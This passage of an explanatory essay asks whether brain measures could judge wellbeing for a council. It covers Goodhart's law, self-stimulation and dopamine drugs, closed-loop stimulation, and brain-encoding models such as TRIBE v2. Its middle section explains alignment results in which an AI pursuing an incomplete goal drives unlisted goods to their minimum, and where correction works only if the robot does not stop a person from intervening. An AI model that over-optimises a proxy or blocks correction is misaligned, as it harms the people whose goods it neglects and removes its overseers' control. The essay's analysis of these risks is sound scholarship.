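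The result makes it less likely that Danes only seem happy because of how they answer surveys. But the people in the study reported their own blood pressure problems, so a national tendency to complain could have affected their answers about both blood pressure and happiness. High blood pressure usually has no symptoms, so people's reports also depend partly on how often doctors check. A council that used blood pressure to judge a park would have difficulty telling whether the readings improved because people were happier or because they exercised more. It could also improve the readings by giving people medication, whether or not they felt better.

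Cortisol, a hormone that the body releases under stress, changes faster. Researchers can measure it in saliva. In a study of middle-aged Londoners, Andrew Steptoe and colleagues (2005) found that people who reported more happy moments during the day had lower cortisol. But cortisol normally peaks soon after people wake and falls over the day, and hard exercise can raise it. If the council took one saliva sample from each visitor, a jogger enjoying the park at eight in the morning could appear more stressed than a bored man on a bench at four in the afternoon.

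### Using a scanner to discourage lying

Brain scans have come closest to helping a group choose a public good, something people can use whether or not they have paid for it, such as a free park. If residents each pay what they say the park is worth to them, they have a reason to understate its value and hope that others will pay. The council may then abandon a park that was worth building.

Ian Krajbich, Colin Camerer and colleagues (2009) tested a solution in *Using Neural Measures of Economic Value to Solve the Public Goods Free-Rider Problem*. It works roughly like this:

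1. The researchers tell each participant how much money the public good is worth to them, which may be a high or a low amount.
2. A scanner records the participant's brain activity, and a computer program uses it to guess whether the amount is high or low.
3. The participants report their values, knowing that what they pay will depend on both their report and the program's guess.
4. The group gets the good if the reported values add up to more than it costs.

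The program does not need to be very accurate. Suppose Ann values the park at £12 but could save £8 by claiming that she values it at only £4. The program guesses correctly 60 per cent of the time. Anyone who reports a low value receives £20 if the program agrees and pays £30 if it disagrees. On average, the result of reporting a low value is

honest resident: 0.6 × £20 − 0.4 × £30 = £0,

Ann: 0.4 × £20 − 0.6 × £30 = −£10.

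Ann would save £8 by lying but lose £10 on average, so she does better by telling the truth. If the program were right only 55 per cent of the time, a payment of £45 and a charge of £55 would have the same effect. An honest resident would still break even on average, but he could lose £55 if the program got his case wrong, which might make him reluctant to take part.

Participants in the experiment nearly always reported their values truthfully, even though the program often guessed wrong. This was an achievement because economists had proved that when people's values are private, no ordinary system of payments can meet all the requirements they wanted, such as choosing the best option while leaving nobody worse off.

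The experiment measured valuation, not wellbeing. The researchers had assigned the values, so a participant with a high value had seen a larger sum of money rather than enjoyed a better park. The group also relied on participants' reports for the final values, and the scans only made lying expensive.

For a real park, Ann's honest value would be the most she would pay, which depends on her income and on how well she can predict what she will enjoy. HM Treasury adjusts for income with an elasticity of 1.3, which implies that an extra pound is worth 2^1.3, or about 2.5, times as much to someone with half the income. Suppose Ann would pay £12 and Ben, who earns half as much, would pay £6. Ben's £6 is worth as much to him as about £15 is to Ann, so he may gain more from the park even though he would pay less for it.

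### The economists' dispute

Richard Layard, a British economist, wanted governments to aim for the greatest happiness. In *Happiness: Lessons from a New Science* (2005), he argued that brain research had shown happiness to be real and measurable, and that people's reports of it were broadly reliable. He relied partly on Richard Davidson's work on the left and right sides of the brain, for which larger studies have since found little support. His case for using surveys does not depend on that work, because evidence from people's later behaviour also supports the surveys.

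*Neuroeconomics*, by Camerer, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec (2005), gives a different reason for using brain data. Economists usually infer what is good for people from what they choose. But if wanting and liking depend on partly separate brain systems, people may choose things they don't enjoy, and brain data could show when this is likely.

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer replied in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008) that economic models predict choices and do not describe the brain, so brain data cannot refute them. In their view, economists using the standard approach call one option better for a person when that person would choose it, without making any claim about happiness. They also argued that economists should not act as therapists who tell people what they should want.

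Much of this dispute comes from two meanings of "welfare". If the word refers to what people would choose, a scan showing that a smoker gets little pleasure from cigarettes is irrelevant. The scan could matter if the word refers to how well her life is going, and defining welfare by choice still leaves that question open. Gul and Pesendorfer make a good case that economists can predict cigarette sales without neuroscience, but a health minister also needs to know whether smokers would be better off if they bought fewer.

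Douglas Bernheim takes a position between the two sides. In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), he and Antonio Rangel proposed that economists should judge welfare by people's choices, except those people make when they misunderstand their situation. One of their examples is an American in London who does not want to be hit by a car, but looks left before stepping into the road and is hit by one coming from the right. Evidence about attention or memory can help identify such mistakes, and some of it may come from the brain.

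Under this approach, a brain scan can help economists decide which choices to ignore, but it does not measure how good the remaining options are. This is a more realistic use of brain data than the council's sum.

### Cost, consent and the law

Suppose the council surveys people who live near the new park and similar people who live elsewhere. If life satisfaction has a standard deviation of 2, and the council wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 points at the usual 5 per cent threshold, each group needs about

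n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (2 / 0.2)² = 1,568 people.

That makes 3,136 people, who could answer the OECD's core questions in about 52 hours in total. Scanning them at an illustrative £500 each would cost nearly £1.6 million. The scans would also be less informative than the survey if the brain signal tracked life satisfaction imperfectly. If the correlation were 0.5, and the park affected the signal only through life satisfaction, the difference would be half as large relative to the spread of the readings, so the council would need to scan four times as many people, at a cost of about £6.3 million.

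Scanning would also leave out some of the people the council most needs to hear from. Hospitals cannot safely scan people with certain metal implants, and others cannot lie still or bear the narrow tube. Many of these people are old or ill. Portable headsets would reach more people, but researchers have not yet found a reliable sign of wellbeing in the headsets' recordings.

Consent is harder to obtain for brain recordings than for surveys. Ann can refuse to answer a question about her mood, but she cannot choose which parts of her brain activity to reveal, or know what a later program might find in the recording. Under European data-protection law, which Britain largely kept after leaving the EU, consent must be freely given, and it is unlikely to count as freely given when a public authority has much more power than the person it asks. For example, a tenant waiting for a council flat might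 reasonably worry about saying no.

Few laws deal specifically with brain data. Britain's data regulator said in 2023 that such data does not automatically qualify for extra legal protection, but that it can if an organisation uses it to learn about someone's health or to identify them. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and information drawn from it, and in 2023 its Supreme Court ordered the headset company Emotiv to delete a former senator's brain data. The EU's AI Act bans most systems that infer emotions from people's bodies at work or in schools, but the ban does not cover public parks.

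California added neural data to the sensitive personal information covered by its privacy law in 2024. The law regulates businesses, so it would not bind a city council. Its definition of neural data also excludes anything inferred from non-neural information, which probably includes the output of a brain-encoding model given only a film of the park.

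## What happens when the measure becomes the target

The problem with the caretaker's thermometer is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. In 1975, he wrote about British monetary policy and observed that a regularity in the data tends to "collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) quote this remark in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* and distinguish four ways this can happen, all of which could affect a brain marker.

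### Four ways for a measure to fail

If a measure contains random error, choosing the option with the highest score partly selects for luck. Suppose the council scans volunteers as they watch 100 films and books the film with the highest score for its new cinema. The pleasure the films give and the scanner's errors both follow bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 10 points. The winning film will typically score about 35 points above average. Only about half of that will be pleasure, so the film is still a good choice but its score exaggerates how good. Manheim and Garrabrant call this regressional Goodhart and say that no imperfect measure can avoid it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as the easiest form to deal with, because a statistician who knows how large the errors usually are can mark high scores down in advance.

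Extremal Goodhart occurs when the search for a high score leads outside the range in which the measure worked. An fMRI signal might rise with enjoyment in every film the researchers test, yet be highest during an epileptic seizure, when blood flow to the overactive cells increases sharply. A council choosing between ordinary films would never encounter this problem, but a program that could alter the films might, by adding a flicker that triggers seizures. Images that a program optimises for a simulated brain raise the same worry.

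Causal Goodhart comes from acting on the causes of the score. The simplest case is the caretaker's match, which changes only the reading. Similarly, giving everyone levodopa would raise their dopamine, but the trials suggest it wouldn't improve their mood. A less obvious case arises when the measure and the goal share a cause. Suppose residents who sleep well have both a higher brain signal and a better mood. If the council helps everyone sleep well, both improve. But the signal was correlated with mood because of sleep, so differences in the signal between residents now provide little information about who is happy, and the council would gain little by trying to raise the signal further.

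People with goals of their own can also spoil a measure. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) describes how French officials in Hanoi offered a bounty for rats' tails in 1902. Residents handed in thousands, but tailless rats were soon running around the city, and some people bred rats for the money. People who wanted the council to build a park could similarly game the scanner by thinking about their last holiday whenever it showed them a picture of grass. Manheim and Garrabrant call this adversarial Goodhart. John and colleagues regard it as a special case of causal Goodhart in which somebody else interferes with the score.

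### More of the marker and less wellbeing

A marker that measures a real part of wellbeing without any error can still be a bad target, because effort spent on raising it is not available for anything else. Suppose a town has ten units of effort to divide. It spends x units on things that raise the marker and y units on everything else that matters, such as health and friendship. Let

marker = √x,

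wellbeing = √x + √y, where x + y = 10.

The square roots mean that each extra unit of effort does less good than the one before.

| x | y | Marker | Wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 7 | 1.73 | 4.38 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 7 | 3 | 2.65 | 4.38 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

Moving x from 1 to 5 raises wellbeing from 4.00 to 4.47. Moving it on to 10 lowers wellbeing to 3.16, while the marker keeps rising. Wellbeing falls most over the last unit of x, dropping by 0.84 while the marker rises by 0.16. Researchers who tested the marker only while x went from 1 to 5 would have found that it rose whenever wellbeing did, and would have had no warning that wellbeing would later fall.

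Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a general version of this result in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and wants more of each. Resources are limited, so more of one eventually means less of another. The person gives a robot a goal that mentions only some of the attributes, and the robot pursues it as far as resources allow. If the process settles down, every attribute that the goal leaves out ends at its lowest possible level, just as y ends at 0 in the example. If one were still above that level, the robot could reduce it to get a little more of what the goal mentions.

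That need not be a disaster, because the lowest possible level might be tolerable. Their main theorem says when it is a disaster. Let U(s) be how good state s is for the person, and let C(s) ≤ 0 mean that resources allow it. The theorem assumes that for every level u, the set of states with

C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u

is compact. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Then for any u, however low, any incomplete goal will eventually bring the person down to u or below, provided that an attribute it leaves out can fall far enough.

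The proviso matters a great deal. In the example, y cannot fall below 0, so wellbeing cannot end below 3.16. If a law reserved two units of effort for everything else, the town would stop at x = 8, where wellbeing is 4.24, higher than when it started. But if wellbeing were ln x + ln y, it would fall without limit as y approached 0. A logarithm is a reasonable choice if y includes food, because no amount of dopamine makes up for having nothing to eat.

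The theorem also concerns only the end result of optimisation. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate it with a website whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the variety of content and the wellbeing of the community. When a program maximises any two of these goods alone, the total value of all four rises at first and then falls, so stopping the program early enough would leave the total higher than it was at the start.

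Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two main solutions. One is to make the robot leave the unmentioned attributes as they are. If the town had been spending one unit on the marker and seven on everything else, with two left idle, the robot could spend those two on the marker and raise wellbeing from 3.65 to 4.38. This is hard in practice because the designer would have to protect things nobody thought to list.

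The other option is for the person to return at regular intervals and either give the robot a new goal or switch it off. In the effort example, she would tell the robot to raise the marker at first, then stop it at x = 5. For this to work, the robot must not waste resources or change things too quickly between her visits, and it must not stop her from intervening. She must also know which goods matter most at each visit, and she cannot learn this from the marker.

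*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that the damage random error can do depends heavily on how common very large errors are. If errors followed a bell curve, the council could search a million films and about half of the winner's lead would still come from pleasure. But if one film in 10,000 contained a flicker that added 1,000 points to the reading, the winner of a large search would almost certainly flicker, and the council could learn almost nothing about pleasure from its score. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when pushing the measure further becomes useless, and strong when it does harm. The flicker would be an example of the strong form if it also caused seizures, because the council would then do better to pick a film at random.

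### Rats and patients who could stimulate themselves

In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner published the best-known experiment in which animals could act directly on their own brains. They implanted electrodes in rats and let them press a lever for a brief pulse of current. With the electrode in certain places, especially the septal area, rats pressed hundreds of times an hour, and they stopped when the current was off. In an experiment by Routtenberg and Lindy (1965), rats had a limited time each day to press one lever for food or another for stimulation. Some spent so much of that time on stimulation that they starved, which corresponds to moving nearly everything to x in the effort example.

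The rats may have wanted the current without liking it, although many people concluded that the rats were in ecstasy. Humans can describe what the current feels like, and their reports make that conclusion less convincing.

Robert Heath, a psychiatrist in New Orleans, gave two patients control of their own electrodes and described the results in *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963). He concluded that people will stimulate some parts of the brain very often for reasons other than pleasure. One patient most often pressed a button that made him feel as if he were about to recall a memory, but he never quite could, which frustrated him. If happiness were measured by counting button presses, this button would have ranked highest for him.

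The clearest human case of compulsion is a 48-year-old woman described in *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986). Doctors had implanted an electrode in her thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, to treat chronic pain, and she discovered that the current also produced erotic sensations. According to the paper's account, quoted in Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008), she ran the stimulator continuously at 75 per cent of its maximum, with frequent short bursts at full strength. She did not reach orgasm during these bursts. At her worst, she stimulated herself all day, neglected her family and hygiene, and developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. She sometimes begged her relatives to take the device away, then demanded it back.

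Portenoy and colleagues concluded that people can become addicted to deep brain stimulation. One case is enough to show that this can happen, but not how often. Christen and Müller (2017) report in *The Clinical and Ethical Practice of Neuromodulation* that more than 130,000 people had received deep brain stimulation over the previous 30 years. Doctors would have noticed if compulsion were common among these patients, but that is weak evidence about what would happen if people could freely stimulate the most rewarding parts of their brains. Most of the patients had movement disorders, so their electrodes were not placed to produce pleasure, and most could not raise the current as far as they liked.

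A less extreme case may be more relevant to a wellbeing measure. In *How happy is too happy?* (2012), Matthis Synofzik, Thomas Schlaepfer and Joseph Fins discuss a man with obsessive-compulsive disorder and severe anxiety who had electrodes near his nucleus accumbens. As his doctors raised the voltage during testing, he felt happier, until the happiness was almost too much for him. He and his doctors agreed on a moderate setting. The next day, he asked them to turn it up a little so that he would feel happier in the coming weeks, and they declined.

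He was not behaving compulsively, and he had already recognised that the highest setting was too much, so a hedonist might ask what was wrong with his request. The best answer is probably that nobody knew how months of artificial good mood would affect his judgement, his work or his marriage. If those effects turned out to be harmless, refusing him would be harder to justify. His doctors could not have learned whether the effects were harmless by asking how happy he felt when they turned the dial.

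### Compulsions on dopamine drugs

Far more people have taken drugs that act on dopamine than have had electrodes implanted, so the evidence goes beyond single cases. Dopamine agonists, which doctors prescribe for Parkinson's disease, activate dopamine receptors. They help people move, but some patients begin to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively. Daniel Weintraub and colleagues (2010) assessed 3,090 people with Parkinson's disease and found at least one of these problems in 17.1 per cent of those taking an agonist and 6.9 per cent of those not taking one.

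If the whole difference were due to the drug, agonists would have caused a compulsion in about 100 of every 1,000 patients who took them. The true number may be smaller, because doctors tend to give agonists to younger patients, who are more prone to these problems anyway. More than four in five patients on the drugs had no such compulsion, so raising dopamine activity seems to turn only a minority of people into gamblers. The pattern fits the view that dopamine increases wanting, though the survey did not measure whether the gamblers enjoyed gambling more.

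A narrow target can miss the harm these drugs do. A doctor who tracked only her patient's tremor would see it improve month after month and might not find out that he had lost his savings.

### Dopamine as the brain's own proxy

John and colleagues argue that addiction is a case of a measure failing as a target, with the measure inside the brain. On their account, a person's long-term good depends on too many things for the brain to track, so it uses dopamine as a rough estimate of an action's value. When an action leads to a burst of dopamine, the connections behind the action grow stronger and the person becomes more likely to repeat it. This works well enough when dopamine is released mostly by things like food and company. But a drug that releases dopamine directly strengthens the habit of taking the drug, regardless of how it affects the person's life. Over time the brain also becomes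 less sensitive to dopamine, so the person needs larger doses and other activities lose their appeal.

This can happen without anyone cheating. John and colleagues think a measure comes under pressure whenever something rewards or selects actions by their score and the system is complicated enough that some actions raise the score without serving the goal. Pressure does not always lead to failure, because other forces can resist it. For example, most people restrain their impulses much of the time, with help from laws and friends. Sacco (2024) extends the argument to the economy in *It's the biology, stupid!* He suggests that firms now design products to exploit the dopamine system, and that economists who equate what people buy with what makes them better off will count this as progress.

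If this account is right, the council's dopamine score would be a proxy for something that is already a proxy. It would have all the errors of dopamine as a signal in the brain, plus new ones of its own. For example, it might count a successful drug dealer's sales as a large benefit to the town, because addictive drugs raise dopamine.

In a commentary published with John and colleagues' article, the psychiatrist George Ainslie objects that they do not explain how addiction differs from ordinary choice. Natural selection is slow, so within a lifetime people can only build their goals out of what they find rewarding. The same reward system produces an addict's craving for a drink and a parent's wish to see her children. Biological fitness cannot show which of them is a mistake, since contraception makes many people better off while reducing how many children they have.

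Ainslie's own answer is that addictive preferences are temporary. One explanation is that people give too much weight to whatever is close. In a common model, a reward of size A that is D days away has a present value of

V = A / (1 + kD),

where k measures impatience. Let k be 1. Suppose a drink is worth 40, and staying sober brings a reward worth 100 three days later. Ten days beforehand, the drink is worth 40/11 = 3.6 and the later reward is worth 100/14 = 7.1, so the man plans to stay sober. When the drink is in front of him, it is worth 40 and the later reward is worth 100/4 = 25, so he drinks. A goal, for Ainslie, is something that survives such reversals.

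This fits the woman with the thalamic electrode, who wanted the stimulator gone and then wanted it back, but it fits less well with someone whose addiction is steady. The people in Parfit's example, who want their drug every morning and have an endless supply, may never change their minds, in which case nothing has gone wrong by Ainslie's test. Anyone who thinks these people are missing out on a better life has to rely on a theory of wellbeing, not on the timing of their preferences. Still, Ainslie's objection exposes a gap in the original argument. John and colleagues say their account works whether the brain's goal is fitness, utility or wellbeing, but one action can serve some of these goals and damage another, so whether dopamine has failed depends on which goal they choose.

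### Stimulation triggered by a brain signal

Doctors have also used brain signals to control stimulation, with some encouraging results. In ordinary deep brain stimulation, a device delivers current at settings that a doctor adjusts by hand. A closed-loop device instead records brain activity and changes the stimulation in response. *Biomarkers*, a review of such signals in psychiatry, points out that the device needs a signal that is specific to the patient's condition and stands out clearly from background activity.

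The best evidence comes from epilepsy. Devices detect the abnormal brain activity that can lead to a seizure and deliver a pulse to stop it. *Open-Loop and Closed-Loop Neuromodulation Across Neurological Disorders Toward Personalized Brain Stimulation* reports that patients in a long-term study had about 44 per cent fewer seizures after one year, and a median reduction of around 75 per cent by the ninth year. Patients who benefited may have been more likely to stay in the study, which could inflate the later figure. Epilepsy suits this method because a seizure is itself a burst of abnormal brain activity. The signal is very close to what doctors want to prevent, so a device is less likely to reduce the signal without also preventing seizures.

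In 2021, Katherine Scangos and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, reported on one woman whose severe depression had not responded to other treatments. *Proceedings of the Eighth Annual Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank* describes the trial's design. Surgeons implant ten temporary electrodes, and for ten days the team looks for a signal that accompanies the patient's symptoms and a place where stimulation relieves them. The surgeons then replace the temporary electrodes with a permanent device that records the signal and stimulates that place when the signal appears.

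The woman's device detected the signal in her amygdala, a region involved in emotion, and stimulated part of her striatum. Each burst lasted six seconds, and the device could give at most 300 a day, or half an hour in total. Her depression improved quickly, and the improvement lasted over the following months.

One patient's recovery cannot show how much the brain signal contributed. She might have improved just as much if the same half hour of stimulation had come at random times, or she might have improved because of intense attention from doctors who expected her to get better. According to *Proceedings of the 11th Annual Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank*, the team has since enrolled four patients and found that stimulation can produce an immediate, repeatable improvement and that triggered bursts can maintain it. That is promising, but four patients are too few to separate the effect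 of triggering the stimulation from the effect of the stimulation itself.

Past trials of brain stimulation for depression give some reason for caution. *Emerging Neural Recording and Neurostimulation Technologies Based on Brain–Computer Interface* describes one trial in which 10 of 25 patients improved significantly and another in which more than 80 per cent responded after six months. Patients in both trials knew at the time that they were receiving stimulation. Researchers then stopped two larger trials early because real stimulation was not significantly better than a sham. Widge, Malone and Dougherty (2018) argue in *Closing the Loop on Deep Brain Stimulation for Treatment-Resistant Depression* that these trials did not aim the current to produce a particular brain response. They may be right, and a trigger signal could help with this, but the failures also fit the simpler explanation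 that open trials exaggerated the benefit.

Stimulation can change the signal as well as the illness. *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* reports on 26 patients with electrodes in or near the nucleus accumbens. In one nearby region, the strength of theta waves (about four to eight cycles a second) varied with depression and passing anxiety, so the researchers are considering using it to trigger stimulation. Long-term stimulation also weakened these waves. If a device stimulated until the waves weakened, a doctor could not tell from the recording alone whether the patient felt less anxious or the current had only suppressed the waves. The same doubt applies to the voltage changes in Alagapan's trial.

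### Limits that keep the treatment safe

Scangos's device responds to a brain signal by delivering current to a reward-related region, yet the woman who used it did not end up like the woman with the thalamic electrode. One reason is that the device has a narrow goal. When it detects a sign of severe depression, it delivers a burst of fixed size. Otherwise it does nothing, and it never tries new ways of making the signal look healthier. An engineer who programmed it to make the patient as happy as possible would have removed this protection, even if the electrodes stayed in the same place.

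The daily limit on stimulation also protects the patient if the signal is wrong. In the effort example, if the town stops as soon as the marker reaches 2, it spends four units on the marker and six on everything else, and wellbeing is 4.45, almost the highest possible. Any limit between 1 and 3 leaves the town better off than at the start, so the limit doesn't have to be exactly right. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a related result for artificial agents, which it calls Goldilocks' Law. Under its assumptions, a very capable agent that maximises an imperfect goal causes a catastrophe, but some imperfect goals lead to improvement if the agent's abilities are limited enough.

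Someone has to choose the limit, though. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that for general-purpose AI nobody can tell in advance when further optimisation will start to do harm. Doctors are in a better position because they can raise the current slowly, watch one patient for weeks and lower the current again. They may still miss slow changes or ones they did not think to look for.

The patient and doctor therefore need to check the treatment against something other than the signal. Scangos's team could compare the device's recordings with their patient's own account and standard depression ratings. The woman with the thalamic electrode also knew something was wrong, but she controlled the dial, and her relatives kept giving it back to her. Knowing about a problem does not help much unless someone is able and willing to reduce the dose.

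Some changes would be easy to miss even with regular interviews. *Losing Meaning*, a philosophical paper on brain interventions, cites patients who, after deep brain stimulation, became more impulsive, lost vitality or felt "like a robot". Researchers disagree about how often such changes happen and whether the stimulation causes them. A depression score might not reflect any of them, so it would help for the doctor to ask the patient's family too, though relatives sometimes dislike a change that the patient welcomes.

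Using several measures at once can also help. *Animal welfare science, performance metrics, and proxy failure* (Browning and Veit, 2024) describes how animal welfare scientists long relied on stress hormones and heart rate, partly because these seemed more objective than talk of feelings. This gave people who looked after animals on farms and in laboratories a reason to reduce the stress readings, and researchers neglected whether the animals had any good experiences. Browning and Veit recommend a few carefully chosen measures that cover different parts of welfare. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem implies that even these would fail under unlimited pressure if they left out anything important, but a farmer applies only limited pressure, and it is harder to cheat on several measures than on one.

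A council could adopt all of these limits by using a brain signal only to find residents in serious distress, capping what it spends in response, and still asking people how they are. It would then no longer choose whichever plan has the highest total.

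## Using a simulated brain as the measure

A simulated brain would let the council compare its plans before building anything and without scanning residents. The simulation could be a brain-encoding model, such as Meta's TRIBE v2, or a whole-brain emulation. Anyone with a good graphics card can run TRIBE v2, but nobody is close to building an emulation of a human brain. An encoding model is like a program that predicts a car's speedometer readings from a film of the road, while an emulation is like a working copy of the car.

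### How TRIBE v2 predicts a scan

Suppose the council makes a short film of a walk through the planned park, with birdsong and a narrator. TRIBE v2 turns the film into a predicted scan roughly like this:

1. The software separates the soundtrack from the pictures, transcribes the narration and notes when each word occurs.
2. Three existing AI models turn the film into lists of numbers, twice for every second of film. V-JEPA 2 processes the last four seconds of pictures, Wav2Vec-BERT processes the sound, and Llama 3.2 processes each word along with about a thousand earlier ones.
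3. The program compresses the output of each model to 384 numbers and joins the three lists, which gives 1,152 numbers for each half-second.
4. A transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, combines these numbers over windows of 100 seconds, so a scene from a minute ago can affect the prediction for now.
5. A final layer converts the result into the predicted activity at each point on the cortex, second by second.

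The developers kept the three existing models fixed and trained only the later steps to reduce the squared differences between predicted and recorded activity. They shifted the recordings by five seconds to allow for the delay in the fMRI signal.

Four of the 25 training volunteers watched the sitcom *Friends* and several films, eight listened to podcast stories, and thirteen watched video clips. The developers then tested the model on 695 other people. The Decoder article *Meta's new AI model predicts how your brain reacts to images, sounds* reports that Meta trained the model on 720 people, but that figure includes the 695 test participants.

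The developers measure accuracy with the Pearson correlation. If pₜ is the predicted activity at time t, mₜ is the measured activity, and p̄ and m̄ are their averages, then

r = Σ(pₜ − p̄)(mₜ − m̄) / √(Σ(pₜ − p̄)² × Σ(mₜ − m̄)²).

The correlation is 1 when the predictions and recordings rise and fall in perfect step, and about 0 when they are unrelated. Predictions of 1, 2 and 3 would correlate perfectly with recordings of 10, 20 and 30, so a high correlation doesn't show that the model correctly predicts the absolute size of a response.

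The developers also compared the model's predictions with the average response of a group of people outside the training data. In the clearest recordings, which came from 176 people in an unusually powerful scanner, the correlation was nearly 0.4, about twice the correlation between the median person's own scan and the group average. A prediction can be closer to the average than a real scan is because head movements and heartbeats add noise to each person's scan. A correlation of 0.4 leaves 84 per cent of the variation in the group's response unexplained, although some of that is noise that no model could predict. Accuracy kept rising as the developers added training data, so later versions will probably do better.

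The developers also repeated some classic experiments on the model. Photographs of faces produced the most predicted activity in the fusiform face area, which responds to faces in real brains, and sentences about emotional pain produced a different pattern from sentences about physical pain. The second result doesn't show that the model can measure feelings, because someone can understand a sentence about heartbreak without being heartbroken.

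### What the prediction leaves out

The developers trained TRIBE v2 on brain scans, not on ratings of how people felt. To get a wellbeing score, the council would have to feed the predicted scan into a brain decoder, and the errors would compound. If predicted activity correlates with real activity at 0.4, real activity correlates with pleasure at 0.5, and the errors are unrelated, the prediction correlates with pleasure at only 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. If the scores are also normally distributed, someone using the prediction to guess which of two films people enjoyed more would be right about 56 per cent of the time.

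The model may also lack the areas that matter most for pleasure, such as the opioid hotspots in the nucleus accumbens and the ventral pallidum, deep below the cortex. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* reports predictions for eight deep structures, including the accumbens and the pallidum, but the correlations were two to three times lower than in the cortex. One of the eight is the lateral ventricles, which are fluid-filled cavities with no neurons. The signal in parts of them still seemed to follow speech and sound, presumably because it came from nearby tissue or blood vessels. This could also explain some of the model's success in other small, deep structures.

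The standard released version appears to leave out the deep structures. The documentation of the Brain Encoding Response Generator lists only cortical output. Docs.rs' *tribev2 0.0.4*, the code for an independent version, states that deep regions need a separately trained model. Fernandez offers an add-on for them in *TRIBE v2 Subcortical Head (Lahner)*. A council that downloaded the standard model to look for a reward signal would have to rely on parts of the cortex involved in valuing things, such as the orbitofrontal cortex.

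Preprocessing probably removed information about mood before training began. For each scanning session, the developers rescaled the signal at each point to the same average and spread. They also removed slow drifts, which is sensible because scanners drift too. Suppose a volunteer was cheerful on Monday and miserable on Tuesday, and her mood raised or lowered the activity in some region for the whole session. After rescaling, both sessions would have the same average, so the model could not learn the difference. If a film slowly lifted her mood over an hour, removing the drift could also remove that effect.

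The released model also predicts the response of an average person. If the cinema delights half of the residents and bores the rest, the council gets a single prediction that may describe neither half. The model does not cover smell, touch or balance, or anything people do rather than watch. At best, it could predict how people would respond to a film of the park, but not how they would respond to feeling the grass and the cold or playing football there.

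### Predicting EEG responses to pictures

In *Concept2Brain*, Santos-Mayo, Gilbert and colleagues (2026) trained a similar model to predict EEG recordings instead of fMRI, using data from 88 people who looked at a total of 360 photographs. CLIP, an OpenAI model that relates pictures to words, converts a new picture into numbers, and the rest of the program turns these into the voltages predicted for each of 88 simulated participants. Unlike the released TRIBE v2, this model captures some differences between people, since each simulated participant's signals resembled those of the matching real person more than anyone else's.

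For pictures left out of training, the predicted and real signals mostly correlated at more than 0.6. The worst result was −0.2, for an erotic picture. Santos-Mayo and colleagues suspect that content-safety measures in CLIP distorted its description of the picture. If they are right, another company's content policy could cause a wellbeing score built on this model to miss a whole kind of pleasure.

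Concept2Brain comes a little closer to measuring feelings than TRIBE v2 does. It predicted the late positive potential, a slow change in voltage that is usually larger for emotional pictures, for 1,078 pictures that people had already rated for emotional arousal. The correlation between the predictions and the ratings was 0.23. If the two are jointly normally distributed, that is enough to guess correctly which of two pictures is more arousing about 57 per cent of the time. This would not help the council much, because an unpleasant picture, such as a snarling dog, can be as arousing as a pleasant one, such as a wedding.

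### Images that excite the simulated face area

The experiments so far used ordinary films and photographs. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, looked instead for images that would produce the largest predicted response in one part of the brain. Their program made 3,000 small changes to each image, each in the direction that most increased the predicted activity in the target area compared with the rest of the cortex.

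The images for the face area contained shapes like eyes, noses and jaws, which suggests that TRIBE v2 has learned something real about what this area responds to. They also produced far more predicted activity than a real face:

| Image | Predicted activity in the face area |
|---|---|
| Random noise | −0.020 |
| Drawing of a face | 0.039 |
| Photograph of a face | 0.080 |
| Optimised image | 0.339 |

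The optimised image scored about four times as high as the photograph. Bladon and Bent used only one photograph, so the ratio might differ for another face. They also didn't scan anyone, so nobody knows whether a real face area would respond the same way. It might, because in 2019 Pouya Bashivan and colleagues showed monkeys images designed with a model of the visual system, and many of the targeted neurons fired more than they had for natural images.

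Some of the score probably comes from quirks of the model, though. When Bladon and Bent allowed colour, the predicted activity rose only slightly, to 0.343, but a fine pink and teal texture covered the face. They think this texture exploits the model in a way that has little to do with faces. The highest-scoring of their five attempts was also not clearly the most face-like.

A program that designed the council's films to maximise a predicted reward response could produce something no resident would want, in line with Goodhart's law. If real brains responded as predicted, the film would be exciting a brain area without the things that normally excite it, and if they didn't, the score would be wrong. The risk is much smaller if the council only compares three accurate films of a park, a cinema and a car park.

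### Virality scores and what people replay

Like Ad Brain Scorer, Bhartiya's *TRIBE Virality* is a marketing tool built on TRIBE v2. It scores short videos from 0 to 100 for how likely they are to spread online. It averages the predicted activity in five groups of cortical areas and gives each group a name and a weight: reward (30 per cent), emotion (25), attention (20), social relevance (15) and novelty (10).

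The names and weights are Bhartiya's, and they can decide the result. Suppose the park film scores 70 for reward, 40 for emotion, 40 for attention, 60 for social relevance and 30 for novelty, and the cinema film scores 40, 70, 80, 50 and 60. Then the totals are

park: 21 + 10 + 8 + 9 + 3 = 51,

cinema: 12 + 17.5 + 16 + 7.5 + 6 = 59.

If Bhartiya had given reward a weight of 60 per cent and reduced the other weights in proportion, the park would have scored 59 and the cinema 51. The emotion score comes partly from the anterior insula, which is active in disgust and pain as well as in pleasant emotions. Bhartiya calls the total a heuristic and warns that it is not a scientific measurement.

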